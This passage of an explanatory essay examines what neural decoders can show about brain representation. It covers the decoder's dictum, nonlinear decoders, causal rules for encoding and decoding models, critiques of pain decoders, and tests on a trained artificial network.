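4. Linear classifiers work in much the same way as the brain's own readout.
5. Therefore, if a linear classifier can decode information from a pattern of activity, this is good evidence that the pattern represents it.

They object mainly to the fourth premise. A classifier will use any weighted sum that separates the conditions, but the next brain area may use a different weighted sum or none, even if a neuron that adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold resembles a linear classifier.

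Neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) are known to represent the orientation of lines. Linear classifiers can decode orientation from fMRI of V1, even though a typical voxel is larger than the columns of neurons that share a preferred orientation. Researchers disagree about why this works. Each voxel may happen to contain slightly more neurons for one orientation than for another. Alternatively, the classifier may rely on a coarse bias in how V1 maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the stimulus. The decoder's success may therefore have little to do with how V1 neurons represent orientation.

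Ranking brain regions by decoding accuracy can also give the wrong order. Most neurons in area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet one fMRI study cited by Ritchie and colleagues decoded motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from V5/MT+. Another study could not decode face identity from fMRI in macaque brain regions where single-neuron recordings show that identity is strongly represented.

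These cases show that the dictum can fail, but not how often. According to the second premise, information should be easier to decode from a region that represents it than from one that doesn't, so successful decoding is at least some evidence of representation. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the same decoder would succeed in regions that do not represent the information.

### Why a more powerful decoder proves less

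Suppose a linear decoder succeeds in 80% of the regions that represent faces and in 20% of those that do not. Its success in a new region multiplies the odds that the region represents faces by four. If a deep network succeeds in 95% of the regions that represent faces and in 80% of those that do not, it is the better decoder, but its success is weaker evidence that a region represents faces, because it multiplies the odds by only about 1.2.

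The retina is an extreme case. Everything the visual system can learn from a picture is already present in the cells that carry the eye's output to the brain. Let $A^*(R)$ be the highest accuracy that any decoder could reach from the activity $R$ of these cells, and $A^*(V)$ the highest accuracy from the activity $V$ of a later visual area. If the picture affects $V$ only through $R$, then

$$A^*(V)\le A^*(R),$$

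because any method that works on $V$ could first imitate the steps that turn $R$ into $V$. With perfect recordings and an unlimited decoder, researchers could distinguish faces from houses at least as well from the retina as from the fusiform face area. Nobody would conclude that the retina represents faces. The later areas convert the information into a format that other neurons can use more easily, and a sufficiently powerful decoder conceals this difference because it can do the conversion itself.

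For this reason, many researchers used only linear classifiers. Ritchie and colleagues point out that the field would reject a version of the dictum for nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. The decoders of the HCP tasks are nonlinear. They also combine signals from the whole brain in a single calculation, and probably no group of neurons receives all those signals. *Machine Learning for Neural Decoding* warns that a network's high accuracy is not evidence that it transforms neural activity in a way similar to the brain, even if its architecture resembles the brain's.

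Restricting the decoder helps only if researchers know what the brain's own readout can do. According to *Use and usability* (2026), linear decoding may be too strict a standard, because single neurons can compute nonlinear functions. It may also be too lenient, because each neuron is connected to only a small share of the others and cannot form every weighted sum. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) adds that the brain is a deep neural network, so researchers have to discover the limits on its codes by experiment. The brain may therefore be able to use information that a linear decoder misses, and when a linear decoder does find information, this shows at most that some neurons could use it if they had the right connections.

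### What encoding and decoding models show about causes

If the brain uses a pattern, then changing the pattern would change later activity or behaviour, so the claim that it does is causal. Weiskopf objects that classifiers are not designed to track causes and work just as well when they infer a cause from its effect. Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions such models permit.

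An encoding model predicts brain activity from the condition, as the general linear model does, and a decoding model predicts the condition from brain activity. Let $C$ be the condition, $X_i$ one feature of the activity, such as a voxel, and $X_{-i}$ all the other features. The feature is relevant in encoding if it varies with the condition, and relevant in decoding if it improves the prediction when all the others are already known:

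$$\text{encoding: } P(X_i\mid C)\ne P(X_i),\qquad \text{decoding: } P(C\mid X_i,X_{-i})\ne P(C\mid X_{-i}).$$

Suppose a picture activates area 1, which then activates area 2. Both areas are relevant in encoding. But if the picture affects area 2 only through area 1, area 2 adds nothing to the prediction of the picture once area 1's activity is known, so it is irrelevant in decoding. A decoding model can therefore miss a real effect of the picture. A feature can also be relevant in decoding even though the picture does not affect it, such as a voxel that only helps to cancel noise in another.

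The conclusions also depend on whether the label is a stimulus or instruction that the experimenter assigns at random before the brain activity, or a response that the person makes afterwards.

| Result for a feature | Label is a stimulus or instruction | Label is the person's response |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant in encoding | Effect of the stimulus | Possible cause of the response |
| Irrelevant in encoding | Not an effect | Not a cause |
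| Decoding result alone | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Relevant in encoding, irrelevant in decoding | Indirect effect only | Not a direct cause |
| Irrelevant in encoding, relevant in decoding | Not an effect, but helps to interpret other features | Not a cause, but helps to interpret other features |

A "direct" effect here is one that does not pass through any other measured feature. The rules also assume that researchers can detect every dependence and that causal effects do not cancel exactly.

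Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to EEG recordings from 17 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They measured the strength of rhythms between 8 and 14 cycles per second in six sources in the brain. Decoding accuracy ranged from 53% to 84% between people, where chance was 50%. The decoding model alone let them conclude only that the instruction affected at least one of the six sources. The encoding model showed that it affected all six. Only two of the sources, one in the sensorimotor cortex and one in the visual cortex, were relevant in decoding. The researchers combined the two models and inferred that the instruction affected at least one of these two sources directly and the other four only indirectly.

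The inference about the four sources is the least secure, because it relies on nonsignificant results as evidence that the sources added nothing. Weichwald and colleagues judged a source irrelevant if its p-value exceeded 0.10, and one of the four had a p-value of 0.126. More data could have changed the conclusion about that source.

The experiment also does not show whether the brain used these rhythms to plan the movement. The instruction changed the rhythms, but the rhythms might have had no further effect. The same is true of the HCP tasks, where the label is the task the program presents. A decoder of those labels can at best help show how the task affects the brain, not what the resulting activity does afterwards.

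Decoding a person's response instead of the task gives better evidence about whether the brain uses the information, but it is not conclusive. Suppose activity in the amygdala predicts how well people remember something, but adds nothing once activity in the hippocampus is known. The amygdala may influence memory through the hippocampus, or the hippocampus may influence both the amygdala and memory. Both explanations fit the data, which rule out only a direct effect of the amygdala on memory.

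### The case against mental-state decoders

Vigotsky, Iannetti and Apkarian (2024), in *Mental state decoders*, argue that researchers can learn nothing about neurophysiology from fMRI decoders, because a decoding model cannot separate a neural mechanism from its by-products. They also argue that decoders are not suitable for real-world decisions and probably never will be, for logical and ethical reasons. They conclude that scientists should spend their time and money on other research.

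*The Hard Limits of Decoding Mental States* (Jabakhanji, Vigotsky and colleagues, 2020) compared three decoders of pain on data from 113 people in four studies. Two came from machine learning, and the third was a map from a meta-analysis of publications about pain. The three decoders' voxel weights were only weakly correlated (0.16 to 0.30), yet each decoder distinguished pain from other states with an average AUC of about 0.73. Smoothing the weights, or keeping only the voxels' locations, made little difference to accuracy. A random 10% of a decoder's voxels did as well as the full set. Decoders of reading and listening gave similar results.

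This is strong evidence against the idea that a successful decoder has found the one fine-grained pattern by which the brain represents pain, because accuracy cannot single out one pattern if many work equally well. It is not evidence that the activity is a by-product, because a signal that the brain uses could also be spread redundantly over many voxels.

Jabakhanji and colleagues also distinguish telling two states apart from identifying one. The AUC measures only the first, because it is based on pairs of scans, one with pain and one without. Identifying pain from a single scan is harder. If the scores for pain and for other states followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.73 would mean the curves overlapped by about two thirds. The best threshold would then classify only about 67% of single scans correctly, if scans with and without pain were equally common. A court or an insurer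 trying to determine whether someone was in pain would have only a single scan.

But the objection to practical use depends on the decoder. CortexMAE identifies 98.9% of single clips correctly, although it chooses from only 21 known conditions. The claim about neurophysiology is also too broad. Weichwald and colleagues agree that a decoding model alone is inconclusive, but they show that researchers can separate direct from indirect effects by combining it with an encoding model.

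No one seems to have replied directly to Vigotsky and colleagues, but earlier work contains several possible defences of decoding. One is that prediction is useful in itself, for instance in brain-computer interfaces. Kragel, Koban and colleagues (2018), in *Representation, Pattern Information, and Brain Signatures*, defend decoders of states such as pain as measurement models, which researchers should validate and revise like any other measure. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) concede that the success of a single decoder hardly constrains theories of the brain, but they think researchers can make progress by testing many models against each other.

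### Links between decoded patterns and behaviour

The most common defence of the representational claim is that decoded patterns can predict what people do. *Decoding the Brain* describes a 2007 experiment in which people had to tell shapes apart. Decoders could identify the shape's category from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a region that responds to objects. In the lateral occipital cortex, they could do so only on trials where people answered correctly. The early visual areas showed no such difference between correct and incorrect trials. This suggests that people's answers depended on the information in the lateral occipital cortex, not directly on the patterns in early visual areas. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites a 2018 study with a similar result, in which a picture's category could be decoded from much of the visual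 system but only some of those patterns predicted how people categorised it.

Later studies made the link more specific. A linear decoder with weights $w$ and offset $b$ separates two categories by a boundary, and the distance of a pattern $x$ from that boundary is

$$d(x)=\frac{|w^\top x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

In a standard psychological model of decisions, people judge clear cases faster than borderline ones. If the brain's decision resembles the decoder's, people should respond faster when their activity patterns lie farther from the decoder's boundary between categories. Ritchie, Carlson and others found this relation with both fMRI and magnetoencephalography, which records the magnetic fields of neural activity. *Decoding the Brain* recommends such studies because they use a model of how people decide to predict behaviour from the arrangement of the patterns. Ritchie and colleagues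 do not claim that such results alone prove that the brain represents the decoded information.

One reason for caution is that brain activity and behaviour can share a cause. A picture that is easy to see may produce both a clearer pattern in one region and a faster answer, even if the answer depends on activity elsewhere. A region may also hold information in an early form that later regions have to convert before it can guide behaviour. De-Wit and colleagues point out that the motor cortex, which controls the button press, is unlikely to receive signals directly from V1. To find out whether the brain uses the information in a V1 pattern, researchers would have to test whether the pattern changes activity in the areas V1 projects to.

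Comparing a decoder's output with behaviour can also cast doubt on what the decoder measures. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* tested a decoder of negative emotion on data from 730 people in four studies. As expected, its output was high when people responded naturally to something unpleasant. The output should have fallen when they reinterpreted the situation to feel better, but it rose slightly. The decoder may therefore be responding partly to something other than the emotion, such as mental effort.

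A pattern may also matter for one kind of behaviour but not another. *A distributed brain response predicting the facial expression of acute nociceptive pain* found that existing decoders of pain could not predict the facial expressions of people exposed to painful heat. A new decoder, trained to predict those expressions, overlapped little or not at all with the existing ones. A pattern that predicts how people rate their pain may therefore not be related to their other reactions.

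### Changing the activity

A more direct test is to remove or alter the decoded information and check whether later processing changes as predicted, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* recommends. Intervening rules out the hidden common causes that make correlations with behaviour ambiguous, because the experimenter determines the activity.

In people, researchers can disturb a region of the cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull, or study patients with damage to it. During both versions of the HCP working memory task, for example, they could stimulate a region that the decoder relies on. If errors increased mainly in the version that requires people to remember the last two pictures, the region probably contributes to that memory, though stimulation may disrupt any harder task more easily.

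Even this result would be evidence about the region and not the decoded pattern, because a magnetic pulse disturbs everything the neurons under the coil are doing and can affect connected regions too. The most convincing intervention would change one pattern into another and produce the corresponding mistake, such as making someone who has seen a house report a face. No one seems to have done such an experiment on the patterns that the HCP decoders use.

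### A test on a network with known contents

Researchers can test whether an analysis gives the right answer by applying it to an artificial network, because they know what they trained the network to do. In *Lessons From Deep Neural Networks for Studying the Coding Principles*, Bae, Kim and Kim (2021) trained a six-layer network to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as cats, dogs and trucks, and then analysed its units as if they were recorded neurons. The network classified about 53% of new pictures correctly, compared with 10% by chance.

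In one test, Bae and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activity of the network's last hidden layer to distinguish cats from everything else. The classifier recognised 82% of the cat pictures, whereas the network recognised only 28%. They warn that a researcher who saw only the 82% would overestimate how well the network represents cats. The two figures are not directly comparable, since the classifier chose between two answers and the network between ten. But the test shows that a decoder's score can be much higher than the performance of the system it decodes.

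Another test shows how an analyst can misname what a system encodes. Bae and colleagues added one veterinary hospital's logo to the cat pictures and another's to the dog pictures, and trained the network again. Its accuracy on cats and dogs rose from 38% to 78%. They traced the connections from the cat and dog units back to the picture and found that the units responded mainly to the logos. Someone who did not notice the logos would conclude from the rise in accuracy that the network had learned to recognise the animals much better.

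Here, the network does use the decoded information, so the mistake is different from the decoder's dictum. The analyst correctly finds that certain units distinguish the two classes and affect the network's answer, but wrongly calls them detectors of cats and dogs. Showing the network a cat with the dog logo would expose the error. Disabling the units would not, because the network would get worse at naming cats and dogs, as the analyst expected. The sound of speech in the HCP language task could mislead researchers in the same way. Damage to the auditory cortex would make people worse at following the story, but that would not mean the brain represents the plot there.

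The choice of stimuli can produce a similar error without any hidden logo. One unit in the network responded to trucks, and whether a picture showed a truck explained 61% of the variation in its activity. When Bae and colleagues left out the truck pictures, whether a picture showed a car explained 30% of the variation among the remaining pictures, so a researcher who had never shown the unit a truck would have concluded that it preferred cars.

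Bae and colleagues cite a case from real neurons in the part of the cortex that processes touch. Researchers often classify these neurons by comparing their responses to a soft brush and to a painful pinch from forceps, and had concluded that many of them encode pain. But the brush and the forceps also differ in texture. A later study separated texture from pain and found that most of the supposed pain neurons responded strongly to texture and only weakly to pain.
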